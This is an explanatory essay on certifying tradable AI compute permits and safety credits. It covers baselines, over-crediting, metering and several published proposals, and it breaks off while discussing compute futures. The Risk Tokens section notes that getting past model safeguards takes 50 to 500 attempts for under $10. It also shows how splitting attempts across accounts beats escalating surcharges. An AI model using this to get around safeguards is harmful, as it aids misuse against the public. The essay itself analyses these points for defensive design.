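# Independent certification of tradable AI compute and safety credits

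## What a tradable AI credit is and what a certifier must vouch for

A tradable permit is a right that a government creates, counts and lets its holders sell. Governments have used these permits mostly to limit pollution. A regulator decides how much of a gas a group of factories may release in a year, gives away or auctions permits for that amount, and lets factories sell the permits they do not need. The best-known scheme is the European Union's, which has covered greenhouse gases since 2005. Carbon credits are traded separately, and a project earns them by emitting less than it supposedly would have emitted otherwise.

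Several writers have suggested something similar for artificial intelligence, with developers trading either rights to use computing power ("compute") or rewards for making their systems safer. Someone outside the company would have to check the claims behind these credits. The question is whether an outside body could make either kind of credit trustworthy enough for a stranger to buy, and keep it trustworthy after the sale.

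Tradable, certified AI credits are so far only proposals, and most of the proposals cover only part of such a system. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, describes tradable permits for the largest training runs. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit the electricity that companies use to run models for customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, includes permits to build computing capacity. These permits go to the highest bidder and then trade freely, according to the passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Other proposals include checking but not trading. Ball (2025) would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers, who would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Lifland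 (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how they use their compute and third-party auditors to verify the reports.

No working scheme for certified, tradable AI credits appears to exist as of November 2026, though a small private pilot could easily have gone unnoticed. *LLM Harms* (2025) says that trading schemes for FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation) still need pilots to test their feasibility. Evidence on certification therefore has to come from older markets, such as those for carbon credits and renewable electricity.

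### Four things called "compute credits"

An allowance, or permit, is a tradable right to use a set amount of something that a regulator has capped. One allowance might cover a million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip of a named type. At the end of the year, a company must hand over enough allowances to match its use, and the regulator penalises any shortfall.

In the strict sense, a developer earns a credit by doing better than a stated baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the action the credit rewards. For example, a company that was expected to use 100 million GPU-hours but did the same work with 90 million might earn credits for the 10 million saved.

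Cloud companies use the word "credit" for something simpler. The "compute credits" they give to start-ups and researchers are prepaid time on the company's machines, and the holder finds out at the first login whether the credits work.

Traders have begun to speak of compute as a commodity like oil. CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange, two operators of financial exchanges, plan futures on the rental price of AI chips, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* gives the example of CoreWeave, which rents out chips and would use the contracts to protect itself against falling prices. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported CME's planned starting date, but Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes both exchanges as still waiting for regulatory approval.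 According to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, was reviewing two rental futures, with the review running until 9 November. A futures contract moves price risk from one firm to another, but it doesn't limit how much computing anyone does or show the buyer whether a model is safe.

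We can therefore set aside vouchers and futures. We can also set aside the tax credits for safety research proposed in AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, which would reward safety by lowering a company's taxes without creating a unit to trade. The remaining two instruments, the allowance and the baseline credit, require very different work from a certifier.

### Why a cap is easier to certify than an improvement

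Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes by where the units come from. Under cap-and-trade, a governing body fixes the number of allowances, and companies can trade them but not create more. Under a credit programme, any company that comes in below its baseline generates new units, so their number is in theory unlimited. Newcomers can earn them too. In a growing economy, total emissions can therefore rise even while many companies earn credits for staying below their baselines. This matters for AI because total computing is growing quickly. A credit programme could reward every developer for efficiency in a year when the industry's use of compute doubled.

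For the certifier, the harder problem is what it has to know. Write $U$ for the compute that a developer actually used and $B$ for its baseline. Then

$$\text{allowances owed} = U, \qquad \text{credits earned} = B - U.$$

An inspector can check $U$, the use that occurred, by comparing job logs, electricity bills and invoices. $B$ is the use that would have occurred if the developer had left its software alone, so there are no records of it. The body that writes the rule can only estimate $B$ from past use, from similar companies or from the developer's own plans, and the developer knows its plans far better than anyone checking them.

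A small error in the baseline $B$ can cause a large error in the number of credits issued. The invented developer above has a baseline of 100 million GPU-hours and uses 90 million, so it earns credits for 10 million. If a software upgrade it had already scheduled would have cut its use to 92 million anyway, the real improvement was only 2 million. The scheme has then issued five times as many credits as it should have, even though the baseline was less than 9% too high. Issuing more credits than there was real improvement is called over-crediting.

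Metering errors grow in the same way. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log their compute in GPU-hours, and they think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6%. On 90 million GPU-hours, that is 5.4 million. Under a cap, the developer hands over 6% too few allowances, which is a minor problem. Against the baseline, the same 5.4 million is more than half of the credits it earned. The error matters more there because baseline credits are usually a small difference between two large numbers, and errors in either number carry over to the credits.

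Compute metering is not yet good enough for this purpose. Christoph rests much of his case on compute being "metered, logged and billed", with cloud providers already tracking use to the GPU-hour. That is true of commercial billing, where customers have a reason to dispute overcharges. But a regulator worries about under-reporting, which customers have no reason to dispute, and a developer that owns its data centre receives no bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". The cap is still better in relative terms because there is a true number to find, even if the instruments for finding it are poor.

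A regulator can set the cap itself badly. The European Union issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed. But a cap is a single public figure, and the regulators later tightened it. A generous baseline is harder to tighten once companies have sold thousands of credits based on it.

The cap is simple because it measures only compute. "Compute is not harm", as Christoph concedes, and a developer could hold every allowance it needs while training a dangerous model. His remedy is a risk multiplier, a factor set from a safety assessment that raises or lowers the number of allowances a developer must hold. With a multiplier of 0.8, the developer that used 90 million GPU-hours would need allowances for only 72 million. A meter can measure the 90 million, but the discount of 18 million, which is worth money, depends on somebody's opinion of the developer's safeguards. A risk-weighted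 allowance therefore contains something very like a safety credit, and certifying it involves the judgement that a plain cap avoids.

### One credit from rule to retirement

Suppose the invented developer, Alder, runs a chatbot. A standard-setter, the body that writes the rules a credit must meet, decides to reward efficiency. It gives Alder a baseline of 100 million GPU-hours for the year and offers one credit for every million that Alder saves while serving the same number of users. It also has to settle financially important details, such as which chips count and whether Alder may move work to a rented data centre without counting the GPU-hours used there.

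Alder's software records each job, the type of chip and the hours, which total 90 million for the year. At this point, only Alder's own records support the ten credits.

The verifier is the outside organisation that checks a claim against the rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Here the verifier compares Alder's logs with Alder's electricity use and chip purchases, and signs a statement if they agree. The signature counts because the verifier is accredited, which means a higher authority has approved it and can withdraw that approval.

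The registry then issues ten credits to Alder's account based on that statement. A registry is a ledger that numbers each credit and records who holds it. Alder may then apply to a separate labelling body for a premium label, which the body gives only to credits that pass a second, stricter screen. Alder hopes the label will raise the price.

A rival called Birch has gone ten million GPU-hours over its own baseline and must cover the excess. It buys Alder's ten credits, and the registry moves them to Birch's account. When Birch uses the credits, the registry retires them, which means no one can trade or use them again.

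A safety credit would involve the same parties, but a testing laboratory would replace the meter. The United Nations document lists both the amount of compute and the results of evaluations of a system's capabilities and propensities as claims that can be verified. The evaluation results are harder to attest to, because two honest laboratories may disagree about a model if one tried harder to make it fail, whereas honest inspectors with the same logs should arrive at nearly the same number of GPU-hours.

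An allowance goes through fewer steps before it can be traded. The regulator creates it before there is any activity to verify, and all genuine allowances are interchangeable. At the end of the year, the verifier checks how much compute the holder used.

"Certifier" is a loose word for all the bodies Birch relies on here, which do different jobs. The verifier checks Alder's claim against the rule but does not check the rule itself. If the rule contains an inflated baseline, a diligent verifier will find that all ten credits conform to it, even though eight of them represent nothing.

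### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

AI credits are what economists call credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for their quality. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that a buyer can't judge some qualities of a product even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether the old part needed replacing. Similarly, Birch's ten credits do the same job in its accounts whether Alder saved 10 million GPU-hours or 2 million, and nothing that happens to Birch afterwards will reveal which it was.

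George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) used the example of used cars to show how hidden quality can harm a market. The same argument applies to credits. Let $q$ be the share of a credit that represents real improvement, and suppose the credits on offer are spread evenly from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$. Real improvement costs money, so a seller will not accept less than $100q$ dollars for a credit. A buyer who cares about the improvement values it at $150q$ dollars. If buyers could see $q$, every credit with $q > 0$ would sell.

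Buyers cannot see $q$, so all credits sell at one price. At \$80, only sellers with $q$ below 0.8 are willing to sell. The average credit on offer then has a $q$ of 0.4 and is worth \$60 to the buyer, who will not pay \$80 for it. At \$60, sellers with $q$ above 0.6 leave, the average falls to 0.3, and the average credit is worth \$45 to the buyer. At any price $p$ up to \$100, the average quality on offer is $p/200$, which the buyer values at $0.75p$, so the buyer will not pay $p$. Bad credits drive out good ones until trade stops, even though buyers and sellers would both have gained from an honest trade.

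Even a crude certificate can stop the slide. Suppose a verifier can reliably confirm only that a credit has a $q$ of at least 0.8. Certified credits then average 0.9 and are worth \$135 to the buyer, while even the best seller asks only \$100. The certifier must be right about the threshold and buyers must believe it, but no one has to grade each credit finely.

### When a bad credit suits both sides

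Unlike Akerlof's buyer, who wants a good car, Birch may not care about the quality of what it buys. If it buys credits only because a regulator demands ten of them, a bad credit serves as well as a good one and probably costs less. Alder would rather sell credits that cost it nothing to earn. Both companies therefore gain from a lax standard, and the public, which takes no part in the sale, bears the loss. More computing goes ahead than the scheme was supposed to allow, or a company releases a model that is less safe than its credits imply.

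The market Akerlof describes shrinks as buyers lose faith, which at least warns that something is wrong. A market in which neither side cares about quality can stay busy for years with steady prices, so heavy trading is not evidence that the credits are good. Guarantees and brand names, which Akerlof listed among the institutions that counter hidden quality, are also less effective in such a market because they depend on buyers who object to poor quality.

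Some buyers do care, such as a company that buys credits voluntarily to improve its reputation, which would suffer if a journalist showed that the credits were empty. A regulator could also give compliance buyers a reason to look harder by cancelling any bad credits they hold and requiring them to buy replacements. Both pressures depend on someone discovering the fault, though, and ordinary use of a credence good won't reveal it. That takes an investigator whose pay does not depend on Alder's or Birch's goodwill.

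### Four tests for a credit

A certifier that vouches for a credit makes four claims about it, and the credit can be worthless even if three of them are true.

The credit must be measured correctly. For compute, the logs must cover all the chips and the right hours. For safety, the test must also track the danger in question, and the developer must not have tuned its model to the test.

The improvement must be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the credit. Alder's software upgrade fails this test because it was already scheduled, no matter how accurate the meter is. Under a fixed cap, the certifier can mostly skip this test. A company with spare allowances may sell them regardless of why it used less compute, because the sale doesn't change the total set by the regulator.

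The saving must be counted only once. Alder and the cloud company that rents chips to it might both claim the same saving, or Alder might register it with two programmes. Numbered credits and a single registry prevent some of this double counting, but not when the same saving is entered in two ledgers under different descriptions.

The credited improvement must also last. Compute that Alder did not use last year stays unused, although Alder may run the postponed work this year. Safety improvements are easier to lose, because a developer can alter its model the week after the test or an outsider can find a way around the safeguards. Carbon traders call the later loss of a credited improvement a reversal. By the time someone discovers it, Alder may have spent the money and Birch may have retired the credits, so the rules must already specify who owes the replacement.

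## Choosing what is traded

The unit a scheme trades determines what a certifier has to know. Some published designs limit the compute used to train models, the production of chips, or the electricity used to answer customers' questions. Others reward developers more directly for safety, and not all of those rewards would still work if developers sold them to someone else.

### Permits for large training runs

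Christoph proposes permits for the largest training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of what the model will be able to do. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over some period and auction permits to developers.

The risk multiplier changes the cost of a run. Suppose a run needs 100 permits before the multiplier is applied, and permits sell for \$1 million each. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits and pays \$80 million. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.2 pays \$120 million for the same run. Each change of 0.01 in the multiplier changes the cost by \$1 million. The second developer would save money on a single run by spending less than \$40 million on a safety programme that lowered its multiplier to 0.8. It would also save money by spending less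 than that to persuade the evaluators to lower the multiplier to 0.8 without improving its safeguards.

The certifier must first establish what counts as one run. Christoph lists splitting runs among the likely problems. If the rules apply only to runs that need more than 50 permits, a developer could divide a run that needs 100 into three that need about 33 each, and buy no permits. To catch this, the certifier would have to trace whether each later run started from the model that the previous one produced, which total GPU-hours do not show.

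Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs its permits before or during training, when nobody can yet test the finished model. The evaluators could judge the developer's safeguards and earlier models, but the new model may behave differently. The regulator could instead set the final number of permits after training. A developer that bought 80 permits hoping for a 0.8 might then receive a 1.2 and need 40 more after it has already used the compute.

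The multiplier also loosens the cap. Suppose the regulator issues 1,000 permits, each good for one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1. If every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, the same permits cover 1,250 units. The regulator may accept the increase if developers have become safer. But if the evaluators have only become more lenient, the industry trains with 25% more compute than the regulator intended, and no more safely than before.

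Christoph compares the multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, extends the banking idea by multiplying a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and other systems it reaches. Mehta calls the product an estimate and would use it to decide how much testing and isolation a model needs. It would be an awkward basis for a traded permit, because Mehta scales both factors against the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. If a rival released a system more autonomous than any existing one, a developer's score would fall and it would owe fewer permits, even if its own model had not changed.

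A regulator could leave safety out of the traded unit. Developers would need a permit for each unit of compute and would separately have to pass a safety test. This gives up the gradual incentive that Christoph wants, since the test would give developers no reason to do better than the minimum. But a mistaken safety judgement would then affect one developer's licence, not the total amount of compute.

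### Permits to build chips

The AI Futures Project would apply the limit earlier, when companies build computing capacity. In its AI 2040 scenario, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, governments cap the production of robots as well as compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that companies pay for permits before they build, which makes the payment harder to evade, especially if governments closely monitor the industrial zones where companies build.

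A certifier would have to count new chips and match them to permits. It would also need a conversion rate between types of chip, because if one permit covered one chip of any speed, manufacturers would make faster chips. This is still much easier than judging safeguards, and the certifier need not know what anyone does with the chips. Like any plain cap on compute, though, the permit gives the public little assurance about safety, and it does not cover chips built before the scheme. The regulator would need other rules for how companies use their chips.

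### Allowances for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi leave training alone, because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. Their cap-and-trade system covers inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Companies that use more than a set number of FLOPs must take part. Each allowance covers an amount of electrical power, and the governing body gives allowances away, since companies might move abroad if they had to buy them. It calculates each company's share as

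$$A = O \times B \times C,$$

and the company can then use

$$F = \frac{A}{E}$$

FLOPs before it has to buy more allowances. The symbols mean the following (here $B$ is a benchmark for efficiency, not the baseline of the earlier example):

- $A$ is the number of power allowances the company receives for the year.
- $O$ is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi take to be the number of FLOPs it uses.
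- $B$ is the power per FLOP that the governing body regards as efficient.
- $C$ is an assistance factor, normally 1. The governing body can raise it for clean energy and lower it for dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic behaviour.
- $E$ is the power per FLOP that the company actually needs.

Combining the two formulas gives $F = O \times BC/E$. A company that exactly meets the benchmark, with $C = 1$ and $E = B$, receives enough allowances for the FLOPs it uses. A company that needs 10% less power per FLOP receives enough for 1.11 times its use and can sell the difference.

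The units need to be corrected before anyone could audit them. A watt measures the rate of energy use and a FLOP is a single operation, so "watts per FLOP" has no definite meaning without a length of time. Energy per operation would work better, with allowances in megawatt-hours. A one-megawatt allowance that lasts all year would then become 8,760 megawatt-hours.

The certifier would also have to separate inference for customers from everything else that runs on the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference, but this helps only with rented machines. Some inference also serves no customer. When a developer runs its own model to write code for the next one, the electricity meter shows the same consumption as if a customer had asked for the code.

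The formula for $A$ also changes how companies will want to cheat. Under Christoph's permits, a developer gains by underreporting its compute, but under Bornstein and Bedi's rule it gains by overreporting. A company that overstates its FLOPs by 10% receives 10% more allowances, while its electricity use stays the same. If an honest report would have earned it ten one-megawatt allowances, it now has eleven and can sell one. Inspectors who have learned to look for hidden chips would instead have to check for reported computation that never took place.

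### Would the allowances reduce computing?

Bornstein and Bedi say that their system provably reduces the computing that companies do for inference. Their proof compares a company's best choice with and without the scheme. Let $x$ be the number of FLOPs that the company uses in a year, in arbitrary units. Without the scheme, the company maximises

$$u(x) = -x^{-k} - ax.$$

The term $x^{-k}$ stands for the errors left in the model's work, which become smaller as the company uses more FLOPs, and $k$ controls how quickly they shrink. The constant $a$ is the cost of one FLOP in electricity, cooling and so on. The company keeps adding FLOPs until the improvement from the last one is worth just what it cost, which happens at

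$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}.$$

Now suppose companies can trade allowances, and let $b$ be the price of enough allowances to cover one FLOP. The company sells whatever it does not use, which brings in $b(F - x)$. Each FLOP it uses therefore costs $a$ plus the $b$ it could have earned by selling the allowance, and the best choice falls to

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}.$$

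With $k = 1$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, the company's use falls from 10 to about 3. With a cheaper allowance, at $b = 0.01$, it falls only to about 7. These figures are illustrative.

The proof is correct if $F$ stays the same whatever the company does. But under the allocation rule, $F$ grows with $O$, the company's own use of FLOPs. Bornstein and Bedi leave this rule out of their model. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, includes it.

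Suppose the governing body updates $O$ at once, so that $O = x$ and $F = xBC/E$. The company's income from allowances becomes $b(xBC/E - x)$, and one more FLOP costs it

$$a + b\left(1 - \frac{BC}{E}\right).$$

For a company exactly at the benchmark, $BC/E = 1$ and the second term disappears. One more FLOP uses up an allowance but earns a new one, so the company faces the same cost $a$ as it did without the scheme and still chooses 10.

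With the same numbers as before, a company below the benchmark, with a $BC/E$ of 0.9, cuts its use from 10 to about 7. A company above it, at 1.05, raises its use to about 14, because each additional FLOP brings in more allowances than it uses up. Although this company is 5% better than the benchmark, it consumes about 35% more electricity than a company exactly at the benchmark that uses 10. At 1.1, an additional FLOP costs nothing and the model sets no limit on use. In practice, a shortage of chips or a falling allowance price would stop the expansion.

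The scheme would still encourage companies to buy chips that need less power per operation, because a company that lowers $E$ gets more out of its allowances and can sell the surplus. But the total number of allowances is not fixed. If the industry's FLOPs double while the governing body tightens the benchmark by 20%, the number of allowances rises by 60%. Economists call this kind of scheme a tradable performance standard, which limits power per FLOP but lets the number of FLOPs grow.

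The revised paper does not remove the problem, because Bornstein and Bedi still hold $F$ fixed in their proof. They mention that the European Union calculates output from a two-year rolling average with 15% adjustments, which would delay the response. This delay does weaken the objection. Suppose a benchmark company values next year's money at 90% of this year's. One more FLOP this year raises the average by half a FLOP in each of the next two years, which earns allowances worth $0.855b$ today. The net cost of the FLOP is then $a + 0.145b$, and use falls from 10 to about 6.4, roughly half the cut in the proof. The European rule also leaves an allocation unchanged until average output has moved by more than 15%, so the full price $b$ would apply to small changes. But a fall from 10 to 3 is far too large to avoid the adjustment.

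The governing body could restore the result by basing allowances on a past period that companies can no longer influence. Bornstein and Bedi describe this method, called grandfathering, but consider it worse at encouraging investment in efficient technology. It would also give nothing to new companies, and they want the scheme to help small newcomers. The governing body could instead measure output in useful work, such as the number of questions answered, so that a company gains by using fewer FLOPs per answer, but the certifier would then have to decide how many yes-or-no questions equal one long research report.

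### Cheaper compute for safer developers

A government could also reward careful developers with cheaper compute, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that this can make a race more dangerous. In their model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Safety may also become harder to achieve as performance improves.

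Jensen and colleagues describe these relationships with three numbers. $\alpha$ measures how strongly safety responds to safety compute, $\beta$ measures how strongly performance responds to performance compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a company's odds of avoiding disaster by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the odds improve by 19% when $\theta = 0.5$ and worsen by 29% when $\theta = 2$. Among identical companies, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, and cheaper compute improves it only if $\theta$ is smaller. The same condition matters for compute permits because they raise the price of compute. Existing data do not directly show whether $\theta$ is above or below $\alpha/\beta$ since, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge,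 there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

In the model, subsidising a company typically helps if it is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more worried. A certificate showing only that a developer is safer than its competitors is therefore a poor reason to give it compute.

Follow-up work by the same group, summarised in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three more careful kinds of intervention. An outside body could discount the inputs companies use for safety research. It could audit companies' spending plans and subsidise all the spending of those that will reach a threshold level of safety. Or it could do the same audit and penalise the companies that fall short. All three improve safety more than compute subsidies that companies may use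 as they like. The subsidy and the penalty, which both depend on certification, can be significantly more effective than the discount, both in cost and in the safety they produce.

This is the best theoretical argument for putting a certifier at the centre of a reward scheme, though it assumes the certifier can tell whether a company will reach the threshold. The certificate has to describe the company after it receives the subsidy. A developer that is careful today might use the extra money to train a much more capable model and become less safe than it was without the subsidy. The auditor must forecast this from a spending plan, which the developer can change after the audit. Paying in instalments, each after a new check, would reduce the risk.

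The discount on safety research requires a certifier to tell safety research from capability research. Gan says this is harder than telling training from inference, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also sell more subscriptions. In Gan's model, a regulator can commit to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, and lose little by it, unless the safety work also advances capability. A certifier who passes capability work as safety work would thus create the situation in which the regulator's loss is no longer small. The developer might also use the discount to replace money it would have spent on safety anyway.

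None of these subsidies is a tradable credit, and making them tradable could defeat their purpose. Suppose a certified developer receives vouchers for a million GPU-hours and can sell them. A less careful rival in a greater hurry may offer the best price. The certified developer still gets cash, but the compute goes to a company that could not pass the audit. Compute given as a safety reward is useful partly because of who receives it, unlike a carbon allowance, which covers the same tonne of gas whichever factory holds it.

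The same problem arises with certificates. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes safety certificates as assets that let AI agents charge more, so that agents with thorough safety checks can compete with faster agents that skip them. The higher price makes sense only for an agent that has passed the test. If its owner could sell the certificate separately to the owner of another agent, customers would pay more for a test that the other agent never took. The protection from lawsuits proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) likewise makes sense only for the developer that earned it.

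### Refundable deposits

A deposit lets the regulator wait and see how a model behaves. Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention deposits as one of several alternatives to their allowances. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. In their environmental version, a developer would pay in proportion to the energy it expected to use for training and get part of the money back if the training or the finished model proved efficient.

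People who propose that AI developers pay a deposit, refunded if their model causes no serious harm, cite the deposit on drinks bottles as a precedent. In Michigan, people returned 95% of bottles after the first year of the programme. A shop assistant can see a returned bottle, but a certifier would find it much harder to confirm that a model had caused no harm. It would have to find out whether something went wrong, whether the model caused it, and whether the harm was serious enough for the developer to forfeit the deposit. The developer often has the best evidence of harm and could lose its deposit by sharing it.

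Suppose a developer deposits \$100 million for three years at 5% interest and expects about \$116 million back. Skipping a safety test would create a 10% chance of an accident, and investigators would trace half of these accidents to the model. The developer's expected loss from skipping the test is 5% of \$116 million, or about \$5.8 million. If the test costs more than that, the deposit does not give the developer enough financial reason to run it, even if the accident would do billions of dollars of damage.

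The safety deposit is attractive because nobody has to quantify a model's safety in advance. The environmental deposit does need a baseline for measuring efficiency gains. Trading would give the developer less reason to be careful, because the developer could sell its claim on the refund to an investor, who would then lose money if there were an accident.

### Surcharges on dangerous requests

*Risk Tokens*, a blog post on using prices to discourage misuse, applies the charge to the user. The company serving a model would classify requests by how dangerous they are and charge more for the dangerous ones. A question about protein folding would cost the usual amount, while one about making a toxin would cost far more, with the price rising steeply if the user kept trying. According to the post, getting around a model's safeguards often takes between 50 and 500 attempts and currently costs less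 than \$10.

Raising the price of each successive dangerous request is much less effective if an attacker can use several accounts. Suppose the first request costs one cent and each further one costs 5% more than the last. An attacker who makes 200 attempts from one account pays about \$3,460, compared with \$2 at a flat price of one cent. Splitting the same attempts evenly across ten accounts reduces the total to about \$3.30. The certifier would therefore need to check whether the company can recognise the same person behind several accounts, as well as whether its classifier finds the dangerous requests.

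The company sets the surcharge as a price, with no cap on dangerous requests and no baseline. The surcharge would hurt biologists with legitimate questions, and the post suggests allowances and grants for them. Those allowances would have to be non-transferable, because an attacker would want to buy them. If the company keeps the surcharge revenue, it earns more from dangerous requests than from harmless ones. If an outside body collected the money instead, the company would have less reason to welcome dangerous requests, but also less reason to classify them honestly.

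### The designs compared

The table includes rewards that nobody could sensibly trade, because they need the same kind of certifier.

| Design | Unit | Cap or baseline | What the certifier must measure | Who loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph's permits | Training compute, scaled by a risk multiplier | Cap on permits, but total compute changes with the multipliers | Size of the run, links between runs, strength of safeguards | The public if the multiplier is too low, the developer if it is too high |
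| AI Futures Project's permits | Newly built computing capacity | Cap on production | Number and speed of new chips | The public and honest builders if others hide chips |
| Bornstein and Bedi's allowances | Power for customer inference | Efficiency benchmark, with a total that grows with use | FLOPs, power, and which work served customers | The public, and companies selling honest surpluses, if others overstate FLOPs |
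| Discounts on safety research | Cheaper inputs, not tradable | Baseline of what the developer would have spent anyway | Whether the research serves safety | The funder, and the public if the work speeds up capability |
| Subsidies or penalties tied to certification | Money, not tradable | Threshold level of safety | Safety that the developer will reach after the intervention | The public if a pass is wrong, the developer if a fail is wrong |
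| Safety deposits | Refund with interest | No cap, and a condition that the model causes no safety problem | Whether harm occurred and which model caused it | The public if investigators miss harm, the developer if they blame the wrong model |
| *Risk Tokens* | Surcharge per dangerous request | Neither | Danger of each request and identity of the user | Researchers if the classifier is too strict, the public if it is too lax |

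Mistakes will probably fall more on the lenient side of the last column than on the strict side. A developer that receives a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 0.8 knows it has lost \$40 million and can hire lawyers to appeal. When an evaluator wrongly awards a 0.8, the developer has no reason to complain and the public does not find out. An appeals process open only to developers would correct the strict mistakes and leave the lenient ones, so the average multiplier would drift downwards even if every evaluator were honest.

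## Measuring compute and checking the reported amount

All the compute permits described so far require a verifier to check how much computing a developer did. Cloud companies already meter, log and bill compute, which is why Christoph treats this as the easy part. But an invoice only records how long a customer rented some chips. A regulator may also need to know how much arithmetic the chips did in that time, who benefited from it, and whether the customer used other chips that do not appear on any invoice.

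### Hours, operations and electricity

GPU-hours are the easiest unit to log. The software that assigns jobs to chips already records when each job starts and stops, and two inspectors with the same records should get the same total. But GPU-hours count time a chip spends waiting for data the same as time spent on heavy computation, and time on an old chip the same as time on a new one.

FLOPs measure the arithmetic itself, and lawmakers have preferred them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, applies above $10^{26}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Developers usually calculate this number from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from GPU-hours, rather than measuring it directly, so a verifier has to check their assumptions.

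Electricity use can be checked independently because the utility company has its own meter and no reason to understate what a data centre used. But the bill also covers cooling, storage and ordinary processors, and it doesn't show whose work used the power.

The amount of arithmetic a chip can do in an hour depends on its type and on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and the newer B200, the two chips that CME chose for its planned futures. Speeds are maximums in trillions of operations per second and exclude the doubling that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

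| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported | 700 watts |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 watts |

If permits are issued in GPU-hours, any single exchange rate between chips will be wrong for some work. At 16-bit precision, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per hour as an H100. If the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, the ratio is about 4.5. With an exchange rate of 2.3, a developer that can use 4-bit numbers would get about twice as many operations per permit from B200s as from H100s. Measuring electricity instead has the same weakness, because at 16-bit precision the B200 does about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy as the H100.

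American export rules correct for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, which gives its total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at either of its two precisions in the table, and a B200 has a TPP of 36,000 at all three. But TPP measures how fast a chip can run, so a chip that runs all year has the same TPP as one that is never used.

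### Converting hours into operations

Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the maximum that a training run achieves is its utilisation. Let $H$ be the number of GPU-hours, $P$ the chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and $u$ the utilisation. Then

$$\text{FLOP} = 3{,}600 \times H \times P \times u.$$

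Take a training run of 90 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision. With a utilisation of 40%, it performs

$$3{,}600 \times (9 \times 10^{7}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.28 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. With a utilisation of 30%, it performs $0.96 \times 10^{26}$. The first run is above California's threshold and the second is below it, although their GPU-hours are identical. A developer near the threshold would gain by reporting a low utilisation, and the invoice would not contradict it. To check the figure, the verifier would need the size of the model and the amount of data, which many developers keep secret.

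Even compute figures that a company volunteers can be hard to reconcile. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta's technical paper on the same model gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At those rates, the run should have needed only 25 to 28 million hours. The remaining 9% to 20% of the reported hours may have gone on restarts, failed chips or stages of training that the FLOP figure leaves out. That gap is larger than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could achieve. An auditor could probably explain most of it, but only with access to Meta's logs.

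### What the futures market shows about standardisation

Exchanges that want to offer trading in the price of compute also have to define a unit of it. Each contract CME Group plans represents a month's rent of one H100 or B200 chip. The contracts would pay out in cash based on indexes of hourly rents from the company Silicon Data, so nobody would have to deliver any computing.

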